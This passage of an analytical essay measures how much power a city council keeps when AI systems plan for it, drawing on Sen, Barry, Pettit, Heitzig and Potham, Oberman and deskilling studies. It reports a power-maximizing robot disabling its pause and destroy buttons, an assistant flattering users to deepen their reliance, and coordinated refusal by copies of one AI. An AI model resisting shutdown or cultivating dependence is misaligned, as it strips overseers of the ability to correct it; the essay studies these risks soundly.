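| Chain rule, AI system counted first | 1 and 3 bits | 0 and 4 bits | 1 and 0 bits |
| Shapley average of the two orders | 1 and 3 bits | 2 and 2 bits | ½ and ½ bit |
| Williams and Beer's parts | 1 redundant, 2 unique to AI, 1 synergistic | 4 redundant | 1 synergistic |
| Responsibility for the exact outcome | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

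*In each pair, the people's figure comes before the AI system's. Degrees of responsibility are not in bits.*

The result also depends on the choice of model. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* describes two voters who control blocks of 8 and 3 votes and both support the winner. If each has to cast the whole block one way, the smaller voter makes no difference and has a degree of responsibility of 0. If they can split their blocks, the smaller voter's degree is 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 if they held one vote and the other voter held a thousand. The paper calls this definition naive and considers alternatives, such as giving the votes weights. Someone applying the definition to a city would similarly have to decide whether to model the AI system as one actor or as thousands.

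Often a council won't know whether its vote matters. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of *blame* as the degree of responsibility they would expect to have, given what they believed beforehand. In a firing squad of ten with a single live bullet, the shooter with that bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If none of them knows who has the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a councillor who believed there was a one-in-ten chance that their signature could stop a plan would have a degree of blame of 1/10 for it, even if the signature turned out to do nothing.

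### Why power need not add up

All of these methods run into difficulty partly because the empowerment of each party, calculated separately, need not add up to the joint total. Suppose the obedient AI system could build a different plan from the one the council ordered, although it never does. We calculate the council's empowerment by varying its orders while the AI system obeys, which gives 4 bits. We calculate the AI system's empowerment by holding the order fixed and varying what the AI system builds, which also gives 4 bits. The two figures add up to 8 bits, twice the joint total.

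The two figures are consistent because they are calculated under different assumptions. The council has 4 bits if the AI system keeps obeying, and the AI system has 4 bits if it is free to stop. But if they want different plans, they can't both get their way. Similarly, the floodgate has only 1 bit to control. The council has that bit if the AI system leaves its switch on the left and the council knows it, because the council then decides whether the gate opens. The AI system has it if the council leaves its own switch alone.

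The same is true of POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure of how well an agent can do on average across many goals. Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* extends it to several players by measuring how well one player could do if everyone else's strategy stayed fixed. On a team project, for example, you have a lot of POWER if your teammates do whatever you ask, and very little if they sabotage your work.

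His main result concerns constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same amount. Their total POWER is generally more than that amount, and equals it only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. For example, two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, because a perfect player in either one's place would beat the other.

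The switches illustrate this result. Suppose the council gets a reward of 1 if the settings match, and the AI system gets 1 if they differ. If both choose at random, the most either can expect is 1/2, whatever it does, so the two maximums sum to 1. If both always choose left, the council already gets 1, and the AI system could get 1 by moving its switch while the council's stays put, so the sum is 2. As players get better, they leave each other fewer chances to gain in this way, and the sum falls towards the fixed amount.

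The theorem doesn't apply to an obedient AI system, because such a system is not the council's opponent. Stavrianos suspects that players with identical rewards would each have the maximum possible POWER, but he doesn't prove it. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a follow-up from the same project, has only a partial result for such games. If he is right, the scarcity of power between people and AI systems would depend on how much their goals conflict.

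In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) considers the argument that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it. He thinks it conflates two kinds of power. *Power-over* is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Bales calls it domination when it is illegitimate, and one party's domination always means a loss for another. *Power-to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing anything. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and her patients can also do more because they are healthy.

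The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, computing and technology help with almost any goal. These resources provide power-to, so AI systems could acquire a great deal of it without people losing any. Bales doesn't conclude that people would be safe, because AI systems could use their power-to to gain power over people or take resources that people need. How likely this is depends on unsettled empirical questions, such as whether AI systems will have goals so broad that they always seek more.

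Bales also avoids calling power zero-sum, partly because we would need a common measure in which one side's gains and the other's losses could be added together. Bits don't provide this measure. A city with a joint total of 4 bits can contain two parties with 4 bits each, so adding the parties' bits doesn't give the city's total.

### A falling share and a falling level

We can still compare people's own empowerment with the joint total, as long as we don't assume that the remainder belongs to the AI system. People's *level* is their own empowerment in bits. Their *share* is that level divided by the joint total, so one can rise while the other falls.

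Suppose AI systems improve until the city could carry out any of 4,096 plans, which is 12 bits. The council chooses among eight mandates, so it now has 3 bits, and the AI system picks one of the 512 plans that the chosen mandate covers.

| | Joint total | People's level | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before delegation | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Obedient case | 4 bits | 4 bits | 100% |
| Discretion case | 4 bits | 1 bit | 25% |
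| Eight mandates, 4,096 plans | 12 bits | 3 bits | 25% |

In both of the last two cases, the council's share falls from 100% to 25%. But compared with before delegation, the council can decide less in the discretion case and more in the case with eight mandates, so anyone who tracked only the share would miss this difference.

Disempowerment means a fall in people's level of empowerment. Kulveit and colleagues define gradual disempowerment as a loss of human influence, and a council whose empowerment has risen from 2 bits to 3 has not lost influence merely because its AI system settles many details, assuming the council's options still differ in ways that people care about.

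Bales describes the hardest case for this definition. Humanity keeps control of most of the Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society there, while AI systems build a civilization across the rest of the galaxy. People can do at least as much as they can today, but they have almost no say in what civilization as a whole becomes. Bales calls this disenfranchisement and compares people's influence with what they would otherwise have had, which might have included the galaxy. Compared with what they have now, their influence hasn't fallen. He leaves it somewhat open whether to call the result disempowerment, because he thinks that depends partly on how bad it would be.

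A falling share can also lower the level if people and AI systems need the same things. Bales points out that someone who develops a new mining technology may leave everybody with more to use, whereas someone who buys up a limited stock leaves less for others. A council could keep its eight mandates for years while the AI system's part of the total grew. But if companies run by AI systems outbid residents for the city's last building land, the council might still formally have eight mandates, only two of which were possible.

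## Is an option yours if someone else carries it out for you?

In the obedient case, the council gets credit for all sixteen plans, although its own planners could carry out only four. This assumes that an outcome can count as the council's doing when someone else does the work. Economists and philosophers debated that assumption decades before anyone could hand a city's planning to AI. They wrote about hospital patients, street crime and the influence of the rich on governments. In each case, they asked how much a *principal*, the person on whose behalf someone else acts, really decides.

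### Effective power and control

The economist Amartya Sen examined liberty as control in *Liberty as Control* (1982) and developed his own view in *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (1985). He distinguishes *control* from *effective power*, though the two often go together. People have control if they make the choices and direct the procedures themselves, whether or not they get the result they want. They have effective power if they get the results they would choose, whoever makes the decisions and carries them out. Getting those results by coincidence doesn't count, because Sen requires that power be exercised "in line with what we would have chosen and because of it" (quoted in Alkire's *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, 2008).

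In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit (2001) discusses two examples from a 1983 paper by Sen. In the first, doctors withhold a treatment from an unconscious patient because the patient would not want it, even though they think this makes recovery less likely. Sen thinks the doctors have served the patient's liberty well, although the patient isn't choosing anything. In the second, the police prevent street crime. Sen doesn't want to be mugged, so this serves his liberty too, even though the police are in control.

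Sen gives a much larger example in *Freedom of Choice* (1987). In 1984, South Africa's national income was $2,340 per person, compared with $360 in Sri Lanka and $310 in China. Yet life expectancy was 54 years in South Africa, 70 in Sri Lanka and 69 in China. Sen attributes the long lives in the two poorer countries largely to public policy, including how food and medical care were distributed, and he regards them as a gain in freedom. He acknowledges that life expectancy measures what people achieved rather than what they were free to do, but nearly everyone who can live longer chooses to. People in Sri Lanka didn't have to run the clinics themselves to gain this freedom.

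If Sen is right, the council can deserve credit for plans it could never carry out alone. But Alkire finds that the surveys development researchers use to measure people's power tend to focus on control much more than on effective power. A council that handed over its planning would look less powerful in such a survey, even if it still got every plan it would have chosen.

Channel capacity has a similar bias. In an *anticipating case*, the AI system works out which of the sixteen plans the councillors would prefer and builds it before they meet. Nothing they do at the meeting changes the plan, so the council has 0 bits of empowerment. Yet each of its sixteen possible preferences would reliably lead to a different plan, so the channel from preferences to plans has a capacity of 4 bits. Empowerment measures the influence of people's actions, while Sen's effective power concerns the influence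 of their preferences.

Several critics, including the philosopher Robert Nozick, rejected Sen's way of describing liberty. The dispute goes back to 1970, when Sen published a theorem showing that no rule for turning individual preferences into social decisions can handle every set of preferences, respect unanimous ones, and still give at least two people the final say over something in their private lives. In this framework, people have the final say if the decision follows their preference, even if they never make a choice. *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (1985) argues that this account of liberty is misleading and that Sen's later defence of it fails. As Pettit reports, Sen pointed out that his theorem holds whether liberty means having your preference followed or making the choice yourself, so it can't settle what liberty is.

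### Power or luck

Someone who always gets what she wants may just be lucky. In 1980 the political theorist Brian Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky, and *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out his definitions. Your *luck* is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and your *decisiveness* is how much that probability rises if you try. You have more *power* the more opposition you could overcome. In Lukes and Haglund's example, if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

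Suppose the council wants one plan out of sixteen, and the AI system would pick one at random without instructions. The council's luck is then 1/16. In the obedient case, giving an order raises its chance of getting the plan to 1, so its decisiveness is 15/16. In the discretion case, choosing the right mandate raises its chance only to 1/8, so its decisiveness is 1/16. In the anticipating case, its luck is 1 and its decisiveness is 0, because it gets the plan whether or not it tries.

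So a council with complete effective power in Sen's sense can owe its success entirely to luck in Barry's sense. This is partly because "without trying" covers two situations. An AI system might build the council's favourite plan because the council wants it, or because the system's designers happen to like the same kind of city. If the council changed its mind, the system would build something else only in the first case.

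Keith Dowding, another political theorist, developed Barry's idea by arguing that luck can be systematic. Some groups regularly get what they want without having to act, because of how society works. His example is capitalists in a democracy. Governments have to win elections and tend to think in the short term, which stops them from moving to a socialist economy, so capitalists seldom need to intervene. They may also have power, but to find out, we would have to see whether they could respond when somebody challenged their interests, which a merely lucky group couldn't do.

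Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists exert power just by doing business as usual, because politicians know that their chances of re-election depend heavily on how businesses behave. Lukes and Haglund also think that chance is an implausible explanation for a lasting match between a group's interests and what happens, since unequal power keeps reproducing the match. Scandinavian countries distribute income and welfare differently from other capitalist countries, which suggests to them that political choices determine how much power capitalists have. Barry also objected to Dowding's account. *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck* (Dowding 2003) defends the account as a better basis for empirical research.

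Lukes and Haglund are right that people can exercise power without doing anything. An AI system might withhold any plan it expects the council to reject, and the council would then have power that no vote reveals. If the system merely shares the council's preferences, the council gets what it wants by luck, not through power. We would need something like Dowding's challenge to tell these cases apart.

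The same distinction applies to implicit alignment, the tendency of economies and states to serve people because they need human work. Workers are systematically lucky to the extent that employers' need for them happens to bring them wages and cheap goods, and powerful to the extent that they could strike if employers treated them badly. AI systems that replaced them would take away both the luck and the power. Dowding would add that people can lack power even if nobody set out to stop them, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' picture of gradual disempowerment.

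The obedient case is difficult to judge under Dowding's definition of power. He defines your power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, across all possible worlds that differ from ours only in what other actors prefer. We therefore have to decide whether the city's AI system is an actor. If it is a piece of equipment, its behaviour stays fixed across these worlds, and the council has power over all sixteen plans. If it is an actor, we have to imagine it wanting a different plan from the council's. We can't say whether the council would still get its plan, because all we know about the obedient case is that the system does obey.

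### Decisive preferences and domination

Pettit agrees with Sen that people can be free without doing the choosing themselves, but he requires more of their preferences. He calls a preference *decisive* only if it prevails whatever its content and does not depend on somebody else's goodwill.

The condition about content means that you can't become free just by changing what you want. If getting what you want were enough, a prisoner could free himself by learning to prefer prison. Sen makes a related point in *Freedom of Choice*. In standard economics, a shopper loses nothing if every option disappears except the one she would have picked, but Sen argues that how much freedom she has is a different question from how much good it does her. If an AI system that always delivered the council's favourite plan lost the ability to deliver any other, the councillors might be just as satisfied, but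 they could no longer get a different plan if they changed their minds.

To defend the condition about goodwill, Pettit imagines an oil-rich potentate who decides on a whim to spend his fortune on his poor subjects. He hires excellent teachers, subsidizes helicopter travel and flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals abroad. Nobody has to accept any of it. His subjects flourish, and they may have every reason to expect him to continue. But they could do nothing if he changed his mind, so Pettit thinks their preferences aren't decisive. If his goodwill were enough to make them free, people with a harsh master could become free by flattering him.

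The philosopher G. A. Cohen, by contrast, counted anything a person actually has as something they have access to, however they came to have it. Pettit suspects that Cohen overlooked cases like the potentate's. But Cohen was asking how to judge people's advantages, and the potentate's subjects are better off for having food, schools and medicine, however little they decide.

Pettit's condition about goodwill comes from an old republican idea of freedom, which he calls *non-domination*. On this view, you are unfree if somebody has the power to interfere in your choices without having to be guided by your interests, even if they never use it. Hobbes and Bentham replaced this with the less demanding view that you are free as long as nobody actually interferes. An employee with a kind but all-powerful boss is free by their standard, but unfree by Pettit's until something other than kindness restrains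 the boss. Guaranteed power, which includes only what people can secure whatever the AI system does, formalizes an idea similar to non-domination.

People can have control without supervising everything. Pettit describes *virtual control*, in which people leave an arrangement alone because it serves them, but would change it if it stopped serving them. *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* treats whether control is active or virtual as a separate question from whether people do the choosing themselves. Citizens have virtual control over the police if officers who ignored what citizens wanted would have to change their ways. Governments may likewise respond to voters because they fear a backlash, because activists speak for people like those voters, or because politicians have to live under their own laws.

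### Four agents

These ideas give different results for different kinds of agents:

| Who or what acts for the principal | Control | Effective power | Power rather than luck | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A piano | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A lawyer under instruction | Over the main decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the client can replace the lawyer |
| A guardian who grants every request | Yes | Yes | No | No |
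| An AI system that anticipates wishes | No | Yes, if it follows what people want | Only if they could overrule it | Only if they would notice its mistakes and could replace it |

A pianist chooses the music, even though the piano makes the sound. She can play anything within its range, and it has no wishes that could conflict with hers. But her options may depend on other people. If a landlord owns the piano and lets her use it as a kindness, she depends on his goodwill. A council with a perfectly reliable AI system might likewise depend on the company that can switch it off.

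A client tells his lawyer to settle a case. She thinks he should fight it, but she settles, and she would have gone to trial if he had asked. If she stalled, he could hire someone else. Pettit explicitly allows that a preference can be decisive when other people act on instructions or because they fear dismissal. But the client gets credit only for what he decided. If he left the wording of the agreement to the lawyer, the wording is at her discretion, like the eight plans under each of the council's mandates.

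The guardian is like the potentate on a smaller scale. His ward makes the choices and gets what she asks for, so she has control and effective power as long as he is willing to do as she asks. But she couldn't overcome him if he came to want something different, so Barry and Pettit would deny that she has much power or freedom. Many guardians instead do what they think is best. Their wards get what they want only when the guardian happens to agree, so these wards lack effective power even in Sen's sense.

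An AI system that anticipates wishes resembles Sen's doctors, who act on what the patient would have chosen. The philosopher David Enoch discusses a similar patient, who arrives unconscious and needs a blood transfusion that would normally require consent. He distinguishes two concerns about autonomy: *non-alienation*, which is roughly whether what happens to a person fits her own values, and *sovereignty*, which is whether she has the say over it. A system that predicted the council's wishes perfectly could give the council non-alienation without sovereignty. In the hospital, that may be the best anyone can do, because the patient can't answer. The AI system could ask the council, so acting without an answer is harder to justify.

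The council could still have virtual control under the anticipating system, but only if the councillors would notice when it built something they didn't want and could correct or replace it. If they could do neither, they would be in the position of the potentate's subjects even if the system's predictions were accurate, because they would depend on its accuracy as the subjects depend on his generosity.

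### When a principal deserves credit

A principal should get credit for an outcome only if it changes in the direction the principal wants, as Barry's definition of power requires. A test that asks whether a different instruction would have changed the outcome rightly denies credit to the council that signs whatever the AI system has already built, but it also denies credit to the unconscious patient, who gives no instruction. Requiring only that the outcome change with what the principal wants is too generous. A spiteful AI system might read the council's wishes and build a plan the council disliked. If each wish led to a different unwanted plan, the link between wishes and plans would still carry 4 bits, as in the anticipating case.

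The principal also has to understand what she is ordering. Suppose the council chooses a number from one to sixteen, and each number stands for a different plan, but the councillors don't know which. The AI system obeys every order, so the council's empowerment is 4 bits. Until the councillors learn what the numbers mean, their chance of getting the plan they want is 1/16 whichever number they give, so the council's decisiveness, in Barry's terms, is zero.

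This condition would be too strict if it required the principal to understand how the work gets done. A patient can choose an operation without being able to perform it, and a lawyer's client needn't know the rules of evidence. But they do need to know how the results of their options would differ in ways they care about. Whether a council can learn this from summaries written by its AI system is a separate problem, because the system may also shape which options the council sees.

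An option can be the principal's even if she can't revoke the mandate. A person can't revoke her will after her death, but the bequests are still her choice. Revocation matters more when the work continues and people's wishes may change. If this year's council gives an AI system a permanent mandate to conserve the old city, the credit for that decision belongs to this year's councillors, not to successors who might have preferred growth. A civilization that gave its AI systems permanent instructions could likewise be carrying out the wishes of people who had since died. The value of revocation also depends on what people could do without the AI system, so even a legal right to revoke is worth little if nobody else can do the work.

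Principals can have power even when they depend on other people. A ruler may need officials to collect a tax or build a road. If all of them refused at once, she could do almost nothing, but she plainly has power. An official who refuses alone may lose his job or go to prison, because other officials will carry out the order to punish him, so each has a reason to obey as long as he expects the others to. Dowding uses the term *social power* for the ability to deliberately change other people's incentives, and says it always depends on a coalition of people with shared or allied interests.

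Pettit's view can fit the ruler's case because he allows that independence from others' goodwill comes in degrees, according to how hard it is for others to impose their will. The ruler depends on her officials as a group, but no single official can safely defy her. To overthrow her, many would have to stop obeying at about the same time, and each would run a risk by going first. So a principal can deserve credit while depending on others, as long as no single party could safely refuse.

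The number of independent agents therefore matters. If the council's planners, buyers and inspectors are all copies of one AI system, they may share a flaw or a goal. They could then all refuse at once without organizing, and the council would have no other officials to send against them. A council that used several systems from different companies would be closer to the ruler's position, provided the systems didn't fail in the same way or work together against it.

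## How much power do people have if the AI might stop doing as they ask?

When the AI system obeys, the council has 4 bits of empowerment because the system builds whichever of the sixteen plans the council orders. But the council may also want to know what it could achieve if the system turned against it, or if the company that runs the system switched it off. Each situation needs a different measure, and a council can score well on one and very badly on another.

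### If the AI keeps behaving as it does now

Goal-attainment power counts the goals a person could attain, given how the AI system and everybody else actually behave. For Heitzig and Potham, a goal is a set of states of the world that would satisfy the person, so "plan 7" can be a goal and so can "any plan with a tram line". For each goal g, they calculate the person's *capability* C in the current state s:

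C(s, g) = 1 if s already satisfies g

C(s, g) = γ × E[ C(s′, g) ] if it doesn't

Here s′ is the next state, and E is the average, assuming that the person is pursuing g and the AI system follows its actual policy. The discount factor γ is a little below 1, so goals that take longer count for less. If events end before the person attains the goal, C is 0. Capability is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. It allows for human error because it uses a model of what people would actually do, which may not be the best they could do.

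The person's power I combines the capabilities for all the goals they might have:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how heavily the measure discounts goals that the person might fail to attain. If ζ is 2, a goal that the person would attain half the time counts as a quarter of a goal. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits of power, whatever ζ is. If each goal is a single outcome, this equals their channel capacity.

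Heitzig and Potham derive most of this formula from axioms. Renaming the goals, or adding one that the person could never attain, must not change the person's power. Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, which forces ζ above 1. They think a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses. At ζ = 2, the first person has 1 bit and the second has none. Delaying every goal equally must not change which of two situations gives more power, so the formula raises C to a fixed exponent. The logarithm comes from requiring that a person's power over two unrelated parts of life add up. The axioms don't fully determine the formula for C, so Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest one that fits, which they describe as a pragmatic choice.

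In the city, suppose the only possible goals are the sixteen individual plans and there is no discounting. With an obedient AI system, the council has a capability of 1 for every plan, so the council's power is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. In the discretion case, suppose the system picks at random among the eight plans under the mandate the council chooses. A council that wants plan 7 chooses the right mandate and then has a 1/8 chance of getting the plan. At ζ = 1, the sum is 16 × 1/8 = 2, so the council has 1 bit. At ζ = 2, the sum is 16 × 1/64 = 1/4, so the council has −2 bits.

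| | Channel capacity | Power at ζ = 1 | Power at ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before delegation | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Obedient case | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Discretion case, AI has a fixed favourite under each mandate | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Discretion case, AI picks at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | −2 bits |
| AI obeys, but councillors don't know which number means which plan | 4 bits | 0 bits | −4 bits |

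The main advantage of this measure over channel capacity, shown in the last row, is that councillors who don't know what they are ordering score lower than those who do.

The negative figures are harder to interpret. Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes has log₂ k bits, and a person for whom chance picks one of the k has −log₂ k. But they also require that every state, including the present one, satisfy some possible goal, which rules out negative scores. The sixteen plans don't meet that requirement, because none of them has been carried out yet. We can meet it by adding the goal of having the city as it is today, which the council has already attained. At ζ = 2, this raises the score in the discretion case with random picks from −2 bits to 0.32, and the obedient score from 4 bits to 4.09.

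Adding broader goals has a larger effect. If some councillors would be satisfied with any growth plan and others with any conservation plan, the council can attain either of these two goals for certain. Adding them to the sixteen plans raises the score with random picks from −2 bits to 1.17, but the obedient score only to 4.17. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the measure, since some goals come in many more variations than others. The council's score therefore depends a good deal on who draws up the list of goals.

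They also prove how the measure relates to channel capacity. If the only goals are single outcomes, ζ is 1 and people always act in the best way for their goal, I is at least as large as channel capacity. For a larger ζ, it is at least as large as

max over p(a) of [ I(A; S) − (ζ − 1) × H(S | A) ]

In the discretion case with random picks, the mutual information I(A; S) is 1 bit and the remaining uncertainty H(S | A) is 3 bits, so at ζ = 2 the result is −2 bits, which equals the council's power. The two values no longer match when people make mistakes or lack information, as in the last row of the table.

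Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures through a third, *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that goal revelation can't exceed channel capacity and can't fall below a floor that rises with goal-attainment power. People who can attain many different goals must therefore have a good deal of channel capacity, but the reverse doesn't follow. If a spiteful AI system met each of the council's wishes with a different unwanted plan, an observer who knew the pattern could still work out the council's goals. In randomly generated environments, the three scores were correlated, but they ranked the same state highest only about half the time.

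### What an AI that maximized this power would do

Heitzig and Potham intend their measure as an objective for AI systems. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they tested an early version in a small simulated grid where a locked door stood between a person and the square that person wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was, and its only reward was the person's power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

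That version also gave the robot a reason to make promises. It modelled people as cautious, so they planned for the worst action the robot hadn't ruled out. A council that planned this way might not order an ambitious scheme from a system that could ignore the order. If the system bound itself to obey, the council could plan on getting the scheme, and the council's power would rise. But the robot calculated people's power from what it would actually do, not from the worst it could do. The worst case affected only how people planned, and Heitzig and Potham say they included it to give the robot this incentive, not for realism.

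They acknowledge that such an AI system might gain more power than the people it serves. Even if it did research and shared all its findings, people might not understand some of them, so only the system could use those. They call this inadvertent power seeking and consider it debatable whether it is a problem if people gain power too. The measure can't be used to answer that question because it leaves out the AI system's own power.

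The system might also resist being switched off. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. A working pause button gives the person one more choice, worth 1 bit, but pressing it stops the robot's help. In their example, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot and 90 without it, so the robot leaves the pause button working only if the chance that the person will press it is below about 1 in 11. It disables the destroy button in most cases, because being destroyed would end its help permanently. The more the robot helps, the lower the threshold for disabling the pause button, so the most useful systems would have the strongest reason to resist being switched off.

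This result follows from treating the robot's help as part of the person's power. A person who destroys the robot loses power by this measure, even if they do so because they no longer trust it. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that this behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases people's power by this measure. But they call for independent researchers to look for flaws in the whole approach.

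Heitzig and Potham's remedy for dependence is to make the system assume a small chance that it will stop working, act at random or even turn against people's power, which gives it an incentive to leave people able to manage without it. The strength of that incentive depends on the chance it assumes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the obedient system turns hostile and builds something the council doesn't want. At ζ = 2, the council's power falls from 4 bits to 3.70. If the city kept planners who could carry out the original four plans whatever the system did, the council's power would be 3.78 bits, so the planners add less than a tenth of a bit. If the chance were 50%, they would add about 0.8 bits. Heitzig and Potham's full objective gives extra weight to times when people have little power, which should strengthen the incentive. Even so, a system that was confident of its own reliability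 would have little incentive to keep the planners.

### If the AI does its worst

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) argues that people may gradually stop overruling an AI system that can only give advice, even though such a system seems safe because they can ignore it. It describes a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later follows it turn by turn and couldn't work out the route alone. The driver still wants to go to the same places but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

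Oberman represents the assistant's influence by a number ε (epsilon), the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. On each occasion, the person does what the advice says with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Guaranteed power is the most that the person can secure if the AI system sends the worst possible messages:

W(s, ε) = max over the person's policies of [ min over the AI's messages of V ]

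V is the total value of what happens, judged by the person's own standards, with later value discounted. Because W takes the minimum, it measures what people have whether or not the AI system treats them well. Oberman presents W as a mathematical version of non-domination.

Oberman defines W for every set of preferences that a person might have. One position definitely gives more power than another only if it guarantees at least as much under every set. Many positions can't be ranked this way, such as those of a rich person who can't leave home and a poor person who can travel, because each would do better under some preferences. When Oberman needs a single figure, he uses the preferences the person had at the start.

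As ε rises, W falls or stays the same. An AI system can use any extra influence to recommend what the person was going to do anyway, so it can still do anything it could do before. This argument requires that the system be able to recommend every action open to the person. That is realistic for a language model, but extra influence could hinder a system whose only possible message was "build plan 7" if its goal was to have the council build something else.

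Even an adviser that people rarely follow could do a lot of damage over time. Oberman proves that the guaranteed loss is at most ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is how often people follow the adviser and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, the most value anyone can collect is 10, and an ε of 5% limits the loss to 5. People who follow the adviser one time in twenty might lose up to half of the value they could have had.

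In his simplest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task that they value at 1 and an easy one that they value at 0. Without advice, they always choose the hard one. If they follow advice 30% of the time and the AI system always recommends the easy task, they average 0.7 per choice. Their guaranteed loss is 0.3, the same as ε.

Now suppose the system always recommends the hard task. The person gets 1 every time, as they did without advice, but they can still guarantee only 0.7. Oberman writes that "kindness does not restore the guarantee", because the person couldn't resist if the kindness stopped. His index of loss takes account of both facts:

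loss = displacement + lost guarantee − credit for help

*Displacement* is how much less the person could now achieve alone because of changes in the world since the AI system arrived. The *lost guarantee* is how much less they can guarantee under the system's present influence than they could now achieve alone. The *credit* is how much more they can achieve with the system behaving as it actually does than if it did its worst. With the kind adviser, displacement is 0 and the credit of 0.3 offsets the lost guarantee of 0.3, so the total loss is 0. With the harmful one, the credit is 0, so the total loss is 0.3.

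A person with a kind adviser therefore has the same total as a person with no adviser, although the first person depends on the adviser's kindness. To see this difference, we have to look at the lost guarantee separately.

Displacement matters when some changes are irreversible. Suppose the council has a 5% chance of following an AI adviser on each occasion, and the adviser always recommends demolishing the old quarter. After a hundred occasions, the chance that the old quarter is still standing is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. Keeping the adviser's influence at 5% limits how much of the guarantee is lost, but the old quarter would still almost certainly be demolished.

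The AI system may also have a reason to increase its influence. In Oberman's model, users who rely on an assistant give the same answer a higher rating, so a system that seeks approval can gain by encouraging reliance. Flattery makes each answer slightly less useful and slightly lowers approval at first, but it raises approval in every later exchange. With one set of illustrative numbers, flattery increases total approval only in conversations of at least sixteen rounds. Certifying at deployment that an AI system has little influence does not limit the later loss, because the system's messages can increase its influence afterwards.

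A permanent cap on influence limits how much of the guarantee is lost. Wiping the system's influence at regular intervals, for example by erasing its memory of the user, removes the reason to encourage reliance if this is done often enough. Neither measure reverses displacement. A cap also limits good advice, and a system without memory is less useful.

The model probably overstates some losses, because the person in it either obeys the advice or acts as if they had never heard it. A real driver told to leave the motorway might guess that there is traffic ahead and pick a different way round it. Oberman shows that someone who uses advice in this way can guarantee at least as much as someone who can't. He also calls the single number ε a caricature, because people trust advice more in some areas than in others.

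The city's obedient AI system advises the council and also builds the plans itself, which corresponds to an ε of 1. If it worked against the council as much as it could, the council couldn't be sure of getting any of the sixteen plans, so the council's guaranteed power would be 0 bits, even though its goal-attainment power is 4 bits.

### If people lose the AI

An AI system could also become unavailable without turning against anyone. Its supplier might go bankrupt, a government might ban it, or the city might shut it down after an accident. People would then have only their *fallback*, which is whatever they could still do without it. The council's fallback is the four plans its own planners can carry out, or 2 bits, as long as the planners still know how.

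Oberman's index treats a person's unaided ability as fixed and compares their present position with what they could have achieved at the start. He acknowledges that unused skills decay, and says that this would add a loss that neither caps nor memory wipes prevent. For example, wiping a navigation assistant's memory might stop a driver from following it so closely, but it wouldn't teach them the way.

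The best experimental evidence covers very short periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems and let a random group use GPT-5. After twelve problems, they removed the AI without warning and gave both groups three more. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the group that never had it, and skipped nearly twice as many. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved too few of the early problems. This removed 43 people from the group without AI but only 6 from the AI group, where weak solvers could pass by copying answers.

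A second experiment with 585 people fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Most of the decline was among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. People chose how to use the AI, so other differences between these groups may explain part of the gap. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, also found lower performance and less persistence.

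Judging people by their performance with AI also makes it easy to overestimate how well they would manage without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases, with AI available only in the second. In the third phase, those who had asked the AI for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People who had used AI did worse in the third phase than in the second, while the others did slightly better. A city could likewise overestimate what its planners can do alone if it judged them by the plans they produced with AI.

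These experiments mostly show what happens when people miss a few minutes of practice. An experienced planner who stops planning for ten years is a different case, and there is little evidence on professionals. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a colonoscopy study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before AI became routine, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it afterwards. But the study covered only nineteen doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' performance didn't fall significantly. The review describes the field evidence for deskilling as one contested observational study, supported by a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational findings.

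How people use AI seems to matter as much as whether they have it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that assistants that guide users while withholding answers can keep them from performing worse when they later work without AI, though these assistants haven't yet made people better than those who never had AI. A city could therefore keep some of its ability to plan without AI by having planners draft schemes before they see the AI system's version. The drafts would take time, and in most years nobody would need them.

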